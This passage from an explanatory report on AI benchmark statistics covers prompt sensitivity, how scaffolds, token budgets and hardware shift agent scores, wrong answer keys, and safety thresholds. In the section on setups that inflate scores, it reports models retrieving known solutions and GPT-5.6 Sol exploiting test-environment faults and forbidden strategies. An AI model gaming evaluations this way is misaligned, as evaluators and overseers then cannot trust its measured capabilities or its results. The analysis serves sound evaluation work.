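Random changes in individual answers could produce this pattern. Suppose that a subject has 100 questions and that on 20 of them, each template has an independent 50% chance of getting a correct answer. The scores then have a standard deviation of 2.2 points across templates, and the gap between the best and worst of 100 templates will be about 11 points. If the same is true of a fifth of all 14,000 questions, the gap in the overall score will be less than 1 point.

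The gap between the best and worst scores also grows with the number of templates, even if scores vary no more from one template to the next. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap is 2.3 standard deviations for five templates, 3.1 for ten and 5.0 for 100. Gaps from studies with different numbers of templates are therefore not comparable, and the standard deviation is a better measure. Sclar and colleagues found a median gap of 7.5 points with ten formats, which on the same assumption corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points.

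### Which prompts should count?

Every estimate of prompt sensitivity depends on which prompts are tested. Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose them. Ideally, an evaluator would draw prompts at random from those that the relevant users or evaluators write. Most of these studies instead used variants generated by a language model or a program.

Machine-written paraphrases are probably too alike. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may make questions easier by standardising their language, or that models may do better on model-written text. Quality checks can narrow the set further. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, a model rewrote 285 prompts under instructions to keep every fact and number and the order of the options, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that either of two judges rejected. Such checks are needed to preserve the meaning, but the remaining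 prompts vary less than those of real users. Faghih and colleagues describe their own paraphrases as a conservative lower bound on the variety of real language.

Deliberately damaged prompts can reveal weaknesses, but treating their results as random draws from normal use would make an interval too wide. Few users misspell half their words or put five quotation marks at each end of a question. Romanou and colleagues estimate that their changes to prompts account for up to half of the variation in whether a model's answers are right or wrong. That figure includes the damaged prompts and any variation between runs, so it would be too high for ordinary rewording.

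Some changes that look like rewording alter the task. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked three small models how the two sentences in a pair were related. To push the answers in a particular direction, they wrote some prompts that drew attention to support between the sentences and others that drew attention to contradiction or missing information. An evaluator measuring the effect of harmless rewording should leave out such prompts, because the differences they cause are intended.

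### When the interval should include prompt variation

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right way to summarize scores across prompts depends on how the summary will be used. A developer comparing models in general may want the average over many prompts, while a company building one product may care only about the score with the best prompt for its task. The same reasoning applies to the interval, as the table shows.

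| Claim | Prompts to test | Include prompt variation? |
|---|---|---|
| This product answers 80% of questions correctly | The product's own prompt | No |
| The new version of the model beats the old one in this product | The same prompt for both | No |
| People who write their own prompts get 80% correct answers | A sample of such people's prompts | Yes |
| Model A is better than model B at mathematics | Several prompts, each given to both models | Yes, in the interval for the difference |

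Giving both models the same single prompt is not enough to support the last claim, because the prompt may suit one model better. Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the formats that worked well for different models, and Polo and colleagues found no templates that consistently worked better across models.

When the interval should include prompt variation, averaging over a few prompts can make it much narrower. The earlier benchmark of 10,000 items had an item-based standard error of 0.4 points. If scores also vary between reasonable templates with a standard deviation of 1 point, the total standard error is 1.1 points with one template picked at random and 0.6 points with the average of five.

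An evaluator who searches for the best prompt should report its score on new items, because its score on the items used in the search is biased upward. In the example of the 100-question subject, all 100 templates were equally good, yet the highest-scoring one would be about 5.6 points above the average by luck.

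## How much does the elicitation setup change a score, and in which direction?

Changing the elicitation setup can move an AI agent's score by more than ten points, though some changes barely affect it. Weak setups mostly lower scores, so a score is usually closer to a lower bound on what the model can do than to a central estimate. The main exceptions are setups that raise scores by letting the model look up the answers or break the rules of the test.

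The setup matters more for agents than for models that only answer questions. A multiple-choice test needs little besides the prompt. But an agent repairing a program may work for hours, and its score can depend on the scaffold, the computer it runs on, and the limit at which it must stop.

| Part of the setup | What can lower the score | What can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The model can't operate the tools, or the run ends too early | The scaffold generates several solutions and picks the best |
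| Tools and internet access | The agent lacks a tool it needs | The agent finds published answers |
| Token budget | The run ends before the agent finishes | The agent has room to find and fix its mistakes |
| Attempts | A single slip decides the result | One correct answer among several is enough |
| Time limit | A slow server uses up the time | The agent can wait for long computations |
| Hardware | The system stops a run that needs too much memory | The agent can use heavier methods |
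| Refusals and crashes | The evaluator counts them as failures | The evaluator leaves them out |
| Rule-breaking runs | The evaluator counts them as failures | The evaluator counts them as successes |

Some refusals happen because the model is unsure of its answer. AssistantBench, a test of web research, tells agents not to guess. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that, with this instruction, some models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, lost points by withholding answers even when they had found the right information.

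### Scaffolds

Switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, had seen larger gaps with earlier models. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, reported that DeepSeek R1-0528 solved 33% of the problems with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with another scaffold. Some models often failed to call Epoch AI's tools correctly, and every run that broke down this way counted as a failure.

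METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in time horizon between METR's general scaffolds and Claude Code or Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. On METR's software tasks, the study compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, which generates several possible actions and picks the best. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%, so the Codex result leans towards METR's own scaffold.

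These results answer a common criticism, made in the essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, that METR's scaffold is "almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex" and hides recent progress. The scaffold may be worse for people who work alongside an agent, but METR's agents work alone, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help to a user who did not exist. The comparison can't rule out a moderate difference, because it covered only two models and METR says that small changes to its versions of the products might have improved their results.

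The best scaffold also depends on the model. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times, with nine models on nine benchmarks, for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with another. Scaffolds written for a specific benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

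A leaderboard can therefore rank combinations of model and scaffold well but rank the models themselves badly. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well 22 benchmarks do both. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is the squared correlation between the measured scores and the scores that would result from averaging over all similar conditions. It was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for models. Even with unlimited tasks, a benchmark's reliability for ranking models cannot exceed

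$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a},$$

where σ²*ₘ* is the variance between models, σ²*ₘₐ* is the variance from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and *nₐ* is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.8 with four. HAL's benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, and Hardy and colleagues calculate that unlimited extra tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

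Some apparent scaffold effects are grading faults. On HAL's version of TAU-bench Airline, a simulated customer-service test, the general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower than a specialised one on tasks that use the airline's database. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to how runs ended. The benchmark grades a run only after a formal ending, and the general-purpose scaffold often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending. HAL graded 98% of the specialised scaffold's runs but only 51% of the general-purpose one's, and recorded the ungraded runs as failures.

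When Liu graded the missing runs from their saved records, the general-purpose scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, level with the competing scaffold. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, which it can do without solving anything. But accuracy also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that require a change to the database, and every newly passed run on those tasks contained the required change. HAL's maintainers confirmed the fault and now label the affected scores a lower bound. Hardy and colleagues used HAL data that included this benchmark, so the fault may have inflated their estimate of scaffold effects on it.

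### Token budgets and repeated attempts

Larger token budgets raise scores a lot on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models with one simple scaffold at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the one used in published evaluations, or above the highest where those budgets varied.

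| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

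The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. A small gain may also just mean that the usual budget is already large. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget is small, but more tokens still made little difference there.

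Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 points on FrontierMath and up to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated attempts can raise a score substantially even if the model doesn't learn from its mistakes. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts.

A user would not get all of this gain. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one, so their scores could not fall as the budget grew. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it did not.

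AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to how long the task takes a skilled person, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. On its cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so the trend in time horizons for models from the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

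AISI still uses the 2.5-million cap for some of its published time horizons, and says that doing so understates what models can do. Without the cap, the models succeed on so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The cap also keeps results comparable between models.

More spending does not always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared results at different budgets on two security benchmarks. Success on Cybench, which tests attacks, rose with the budget. On BOTS v1, which tests investigating attacks, agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had missed the key evidence. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Chance would produce about that number if the setting made no difference, so the result is weak evidence of harm, but it does count against a general benefit.

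When METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, the model's time horizon barely changed.

### Hardware and servers

Memory limits alone can change a score by several points, as Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) shows. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. These ranged from no limit to a strict setting that gave each task exactly the computing resources the benchmark recommends and stopped any run that exceeded them, even for a moment.

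The score was 6 points higher with no resource limit than with the strictest one, a statistically significant difference. Tripling the strictest limit cut the share of runs lost to infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but did not clearly change the score, because most of the runs that avoided these errors still failed the task. Between that level and no limit, the score rose by almost 4 points, more than the remaining drop in errors could explain. The agents could now use methods that needed more memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing a large set of standard packages, which exhausted a small memory allowance before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory.

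On SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources, increasing the memory fivefold raised scores by only 1.5 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because its servers were slower when busy, but did not measure this effect. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on such benchmarks unless they know the setups match.

Hardware can also change scores by altering how numbers are rounded, even at temperature zero. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. If two next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, which can then change the rest of a long chain of reasoning. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the order can depend on which other users' requests a server is processing at the same time.

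Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much scores varied at temperature zero across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of questions processed together). For a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9 points on AIME'24, a 30-problem mathematics contest, and 1 point on MATH500, which has 500 problems. The variation almost disappeared when the calculations used higher-precision numbers.

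The 9-point standard deviation comes mostly from the test being short. If a model had an independent 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems, its score would also have a standard deviation of 9 points. Rounding improved some answers and worsened others, roughly as letting the model answer at random temperatures above zero would. The usual interval for new items already includes this error, as it does other variation between runs.

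Agents' scores also vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two scaffolds. The score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points.

Faults in the service that supplies a model almost always lower its score, and running the same faulty service again does not remove them. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting open-weight models returned errors, empty replies or answers cut off too early. In its comparison, Epoch AI counted errors that persisted after three retries as failures. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on TAU-bench between its own interface and a standard one.

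### Setups that raise scores too far

Setup errors can also inflate a score. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, examined successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of them the model had retrieved the known solution instead of working it out. After Cursor blocked access to the code's later history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the drop may reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation.

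The evaluator must also decide how to score runs in which a model broke the rules. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies on some tasks. METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct, and the estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs.

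| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Counting the runs as failures underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for such a capable model. The first interval, 5 to 40 hours, contains neither of the other two estimates because it was calculated with METR's scoring rule held fixed.

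Unlike random error, uncertainty about how to score runs in which a model breaks the rules might shrink with a better setup. METR believes that scaffold prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model breaks the rules. Clearer instructions and a more secure test environment could therefore produce more runs that everyone would score the same way.

### Why the error is one-sided

Rewording a prompt can raise or lower a score, so an evaluator can average over many wordings. But setups can often be ranked from worse to better. For example, an agent with more memory or a larger token budget can usually do everything it could do with less, and sometimes more. If a model succeeds without cheating, it can solve the task at least sometimes, but a failure may be due only to the setup.

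A simple formula for the score is

$$S = C - D + \epsilon,$$

where *C* is the model's accuracy with the best setup that someone could reasonably build, *D* is the loss from using a weaker one, and ε is random error. *D* can be zero but not negative, provided that the evaluator has prevented leaks and rule-breaking. The usual interval allows for ε and assumes in effect that *D* is zero.

Suppose the model from the first section has an accuracy of 80% with the evaluator's setup and would reach 85% with a better one. With 400 items and a standard error of 2 points, the nominal 95% interval would contain 85% only about 29% of the time, and when it missed, it would almost always be too low. Adding items would not help, as with a faulty answer key. Averaging over several weak setups would not help either, because they all lower the score.

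Evidence of weak elicitation is a reason to raise only the upper limit of the interval. If the score is 80% and the interval runs from 76% to 84%, the 84% should go up and the 76% should stay where it is. To set the upper limit, the evaluator needs evidence about what better setups achieve. AISI, for example, tests models at several token budgets. It is also working on a way to tell when a budget is large enough, by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. If scores stop rising as the budget grows, that is some evidence that the model has reached its limit, but not proof, since a different scaffold might still help. An evaluator who tries many setups should also test the best one on new items, as with prompts, because its score may be high partly by chance.

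### A safety threshold

Suppose a safety rule requires extra safeguards if a model can reach 50% on a benchmark. A model scores 42% on about 585 items, with a 95% interval from 38% to 46%. The whole interval is below 50%, so the evaluator might conclude the model is safely under the threshold.

Suppose that a better scaffold and a larger budget would add 10 points, a gain similar to several of those above. The score would be 52%, with an interval from 48% to 56%, and the model would more likely than not be over the threshold. Without testing the better setup, the evaluator knows only that the gain could be anywhere from 0 to 10 points, so the reasonable range is 38% to 56%.

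Even a smaller gain of 4 points would raise the upper end of the interval to the threshold, and a gain of 8 points would raise the score itself to it. An evaluator who considers every gain from 0 to 10 points equally likely, and has no other information about the model, should estimate about a 22% chance that it can reach 50%. If the evaluator ignored elicitation, the same calculation would give a chance of less than 0.01%.

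The correction applies only to scores below the threshold. If the model had scored 55%, with an interval from 51% to 59%, weak elicitation would be no reason to doubt that it had crossed the threshold. The evaluator would instead need to check for leaked answers and rule-breaking.

Evaluators can use other evidence when they cannot measure a model reliably. METR could not obtain a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places the model below the lower "High" threshold for self-improvement, but OpenAI treats it as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks.

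### When the best setup is the wrong one

The relevant setup depends on how the score will be used. A safety evaluator may need to know what a well-funded group could achieve with a model, while a company choosing a coding assistant needs to know how it will perform with the tools, limits and budget its staff will use. For the company, a score from an elaborate setup would be too high, and a score from the ordinary setup would not be an underestimate. On misuse, McFadyen and colleagues make the related point that results at low budgets help show what people with few resources could do.

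Ordinary use may also require a different standard of success. SWE-bench Verified counts a solution as correct if it passes automatic tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of some of the benchmark's software projects reviewed solutions written by AI agents and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. A better scaffold might increase the number of solutions that pass the tests by more than it increases the number that maintainers would accept.

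Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to measure the most that current AI can do. A standard scaffold makes a comparison easier to reproduce but not necessarily fair. METR's early results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 does better with Triframe, so using either scaffold for both models would favour one of them.

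Readers need to know which setup evaluators used. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes its setup unusually fully. Every agent used the OpenCode scaffold, one graphics processor with 40 GB of memory, eight processor cores, 10 hours and 5 million tokens. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also lists the tools, token limits and network restrictions, and numbers each version of the setup. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores improved significantly, so its main chart now shows only results from the new version onwards.

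## What happens when the benchmark's own answers are wrong?

When a reference answer or an automatic test is wrong, a model can lose points for correct work, and the usual error bar does not account for this loss. Some faults instead give credit for wrong work. Recent audits of four leading benchmarks found faults in roughly 15% to 40% of the items.

### How wrong keys and faulty tests arise

Some wrong answers in benchmark keys are clerical errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an early audit, found questions for which the source gave B as the answer but MMLU listed C. Other errors come from automatic processing. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a set of medical calculations in which a language model had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, and a program had counted one part of a coma score twice. Such mistakes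 spread because developers often build new benchmarks from old ones. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced some wrong labels to source datasets that later benchmarks had copied unchanged.

Experts also make mistakes on hard questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, give an example from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The question describes a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word, and asks what share of the words would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The answer key gave less than 100%, on the grounds that hardware introduces tiny rounding differences, but the correct theoretical answer is exactly 100%.

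An ambiguous question may have two defensible answers, but the answer key lists only one. Other questions have no right answer. For example, one question in the medical set required a sodium correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

Programming benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key. Most take those tests from real software projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check all three faults that the original change fixed, but the description covers only one. Tests can also be too weak, so that an incomplete solution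 passes.

Even when the answer key is correct, the grading program can score answers incorrectly, as in several of the prompt studies. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* mentions a grader that rejects "4.00" when the key lists "4".

### What a wrong key does to the score

Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, *e* the share of items with a wrong key, and *m* the chance that a wrong answer happens to match a wrong key. If the key's errors have nothing to do with how hard the items are, then

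$$\text{observed accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)\,e\,m.$$

The first term counts correct answers to items with a correct key. The second counts wrong answers that match a wrong key. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 98% on a 1,000-item benchmark, 5% of the keys are wrong, and *m* is 10%. The observed accuracy is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 93.1%. The item-only interval runs from about 91.5% to 94.7%, and the true value of 98% is six standard errors above the score. The interval is valid only as an estimate of how often the model agrees with the published key.

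A perfect model would score 95% on this benchmark, so improvements near the top are hard to recognise. For example, a model that halves its true error rate from 2% to 1% lowers its measured error rate only from 6.9% to 5.9%.

*m* depends on the type of item. It is close to zero when the answer is a long number. With four answer options, it is about a third if wrong answers are spread evenly, and it can be higher if the model repeats the key's mistake or has seen the key in training. OpenAI first noticed such leaks in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the model recalled a required parameter from the software's release notes.

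The formula changes if wrong keys gather among the hardest items, because a model that would have failed those items anyway has little to lose. In general, the score is

$$a - e\,a_w + e(1-a_w)\,m,$$

where *a_w* is the model's true accuracy on the items with wrong keys. Suppose a weaker model, B, has a true accuracy of 90% and fails exactly the 100 hardest items, while the 98% model, A, fails only 20 of them. If the 50 wrong keys are a random half of those 100 items, *a_w* is 80% for A and zero for B.

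| Where the 50 wrong keys are | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (correct key) | 98.0% | 90.0% | 8.0 points |
| Spread at random | 93.1% | 85.5% | 7.6 points |
| Among the 100 hardest items | 94.1% | 90.5% | 3.6 points |

Randomly spread errors lower both scores but hardly change the difference between them. Errors among the hardest items lower each score less but cut A's lead by more than half.

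In real benchmarks, wrong answer keys seem to be more common among hard items, partly because a wrong key makes an easy item look hard. *From Small to Large* (2026) used a language model to check the keys of 612 medical questions, then had a second reviewer try to defend each flagged key. The flag stood for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models had missed, 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and none of 60 random questions that all twelve had answered correctly according to the key. The last result is expected, because twelve models can all match a wrong key only if they all give the same wrong answer.

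### What recent audits found

| Benchmark | Items checked | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because a model often failed them | 59% of the 138 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, flagged by an automatic filter | 27% or 34% of all 731, depending on the reviewers |
| HLE, chemistry and biology | All 321 text-only questions | About 30% |
| HLE, all subjects | Samples of 200 questions | 15% |
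| FrontierMath | The whole benchmark | 42% |

OpenAI chose the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The 59% they found faulty amount to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. That is a lower limit, because nobody reviewed the other 362 tasks. Since o3 reliably passed those, their tests evidently do not reject all correct solutions, but they could still accept incorrect ones.

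OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. The best models had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only sound tasks could score at most about 70%, so the top score must include some passes on broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, since the engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Copied solutions, which Cursor found in its own study of the benchmark, probably explain more.

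FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI research agents, did the chemistry and biology audit of HLE. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used independent experts and an agent that searches the scientific literature. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. The benchmark's own paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), gives lower figures. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough. With 200 questions, the 95% interval around 15.4% runs from about 11% to 21%.

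HLE's selection method helps explain such high rates. It kept questions that leading models failed, and models nearly always fail a question with a wrong key. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and that models correctly answer 80% of the rest. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. Human review did little to remove the faulty questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

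Zhai and colleagues, all at Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation of the answer, which is not scored. On the text-only questions, the revisions raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 33% to 43% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 40% to 48%. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. GPT-5.2's two gains imply that such questions make up about a quarter of the text-only set.

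The repaired questions were also easier than the others for most of the models. Grok 4.1 got 43% of them right, against about 24% of the rest. This fits the selection effect, since an easy question could get past the filter if its key was wrong. But Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers as evidence when they revised the key, which may have biased some of the new answers towards answers that models tend to give.

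FrontierMath shows how much an estimated error rate depends on the reviewers. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI released a new version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Epoch AI had added problems since 2024, but that can hardly explain an eightfold increase, so the first reviewers probably missed most of the errors.

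Corrections often have little effect on how models rank. On the new FrontierMath, all models score higher but rank in a similar order, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In *From Small to Large*, removing the 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points, and the only change in ranking was that two tied models were no longer tied. But *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database queries in which corrections changed the ranking of methods.

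### The trouble with checking only the failures

Questions that models fail are more likely to have faults, so auditors with little time start there. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, reviewed only the questions that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong answer keys. But this approach biases the correction upward, because it can add points but never finds the questions where a model got credit for a wrong answer.

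The model from the earlier example gets 320 of 400 items right, a score of 80%. If an auditor checks only the 80 failures and finds 16 answers that deserved credit, the score rises to 84%. But if weak tests also let through 12 wrong solutions among the 320 passes, the true accuracy is only 81%. A random sample of 100 items would contain, on average, four answers that wrongly failed and three that wrongly passed, which gives the correct net adjustment of one point.

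Auditors may also wrongly apply the error rate among suspicious items to the whole benchmark. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a test set of 8,552 pairs of answers, each labelled with the answer people preferred. A model judged 31.5% of the suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 18.4% of randomly chosen labels.

Comparisons between models also suffer if auditors review the failures of only some models. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, identified this problem in its own work and called it "unfair". The study then reviewed 532 other answers that had each come up at least six times, accepted three, and rescored every model. The bias in this case was tiny.

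Agreement between models can also help identify wrong answers in the key, but it misses many. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Yue and Vance, who gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models. All 12 agreed on an answer that contradicted the key in 69 cases, and the key was wrong in at least 63 of them. But this method missed 51 of 85 errors that the 2024 audit had already corrected. Land's method flags items on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

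### Correcting the score and the interval

A random audit can correct both the score and its error bar. The auditor regrades the model's answers to *n* of the *N* items, chosen at random, and adds the average change to the original score. The variance of the corrected score is

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2}{N} + \sigma_d^2\left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}\right),$$

where σ²*_y* is the variance of the correct grades between items and σ²*_d* is the variance of the changes. The second term is the price of checking only some of the items.

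In the example with 1,000 items and a score of 93.1%, suppose the auditor checks 200 items and finds ten correct answers marked wrong and no wrong answers marked correct. This correction adds 5 points, which raises the estimate to 98.1%, with a 95% interval from about 95% to 100%. The interval is wider than the item-only interval but contains the true accuracy. Checking all 1,000 items would narrow it to roughly 97% to 99%.

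An evaluator who knows the error rate but cannot regrade the answers can solve the first formula for *a*. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does this for the more general case in which human graders sometimes accept wrong answers and reject right ones. With *e* at 5% and *m* at 10%, a score of 93.1% recovers the true accuracy of 98%. This calculation assumes that errors are unrelated to difficulty and that *e* is accurate, so the evaluator should repeat it for a range of plausible values of *e*.

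An audit can also check more of the suspicious items without biasing its estimate if it randomly samples every group and weights each group by its size, as the soil scientist did with her two regions. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) audited a benchmark of database queries this way, using human reviewers who did not know which items were under suspicion. It estimated that 17.5% of the 508 reference queries were defective.

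No sampling plan can correct for reviewers' mistakes. In the study of preference labels, one model confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of three models agreed on only 118 of them, and all three on only 38. Models that check answer keys may also share misconceptions with the models being tested. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which presents an automatic auditing tool, says that the tool's findings still need an expert's judgement.

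Evaluators should publish scores on both the original and the corrected items, so readers can see how much the correction matters and still compare new results with old ones. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) similarly proposes that every programming leaderboard publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. Where possible, evaluators should repair items rather than delete them, because deletion changes the mix of questions. If auditors delete mostly hard items, scores will rise even if their answer keys were right.

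## How uncertain are AI time horizons once errors in human task times are counted?

The time horizons of the strongest AI models are uncertain by a factor of two to five, even if every human task time is exactly right. Random errors in those times widen the intervals only slightly, but they also bias the estimates. Correcting the bias might lower the longest horizons by about 30%, while counting failed human attempts would raise them by a similar amount. An error shared by all the times could move every horizon by a factor of two, though it would barely change the estimated rate of progress.

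### From task times to a time horizon

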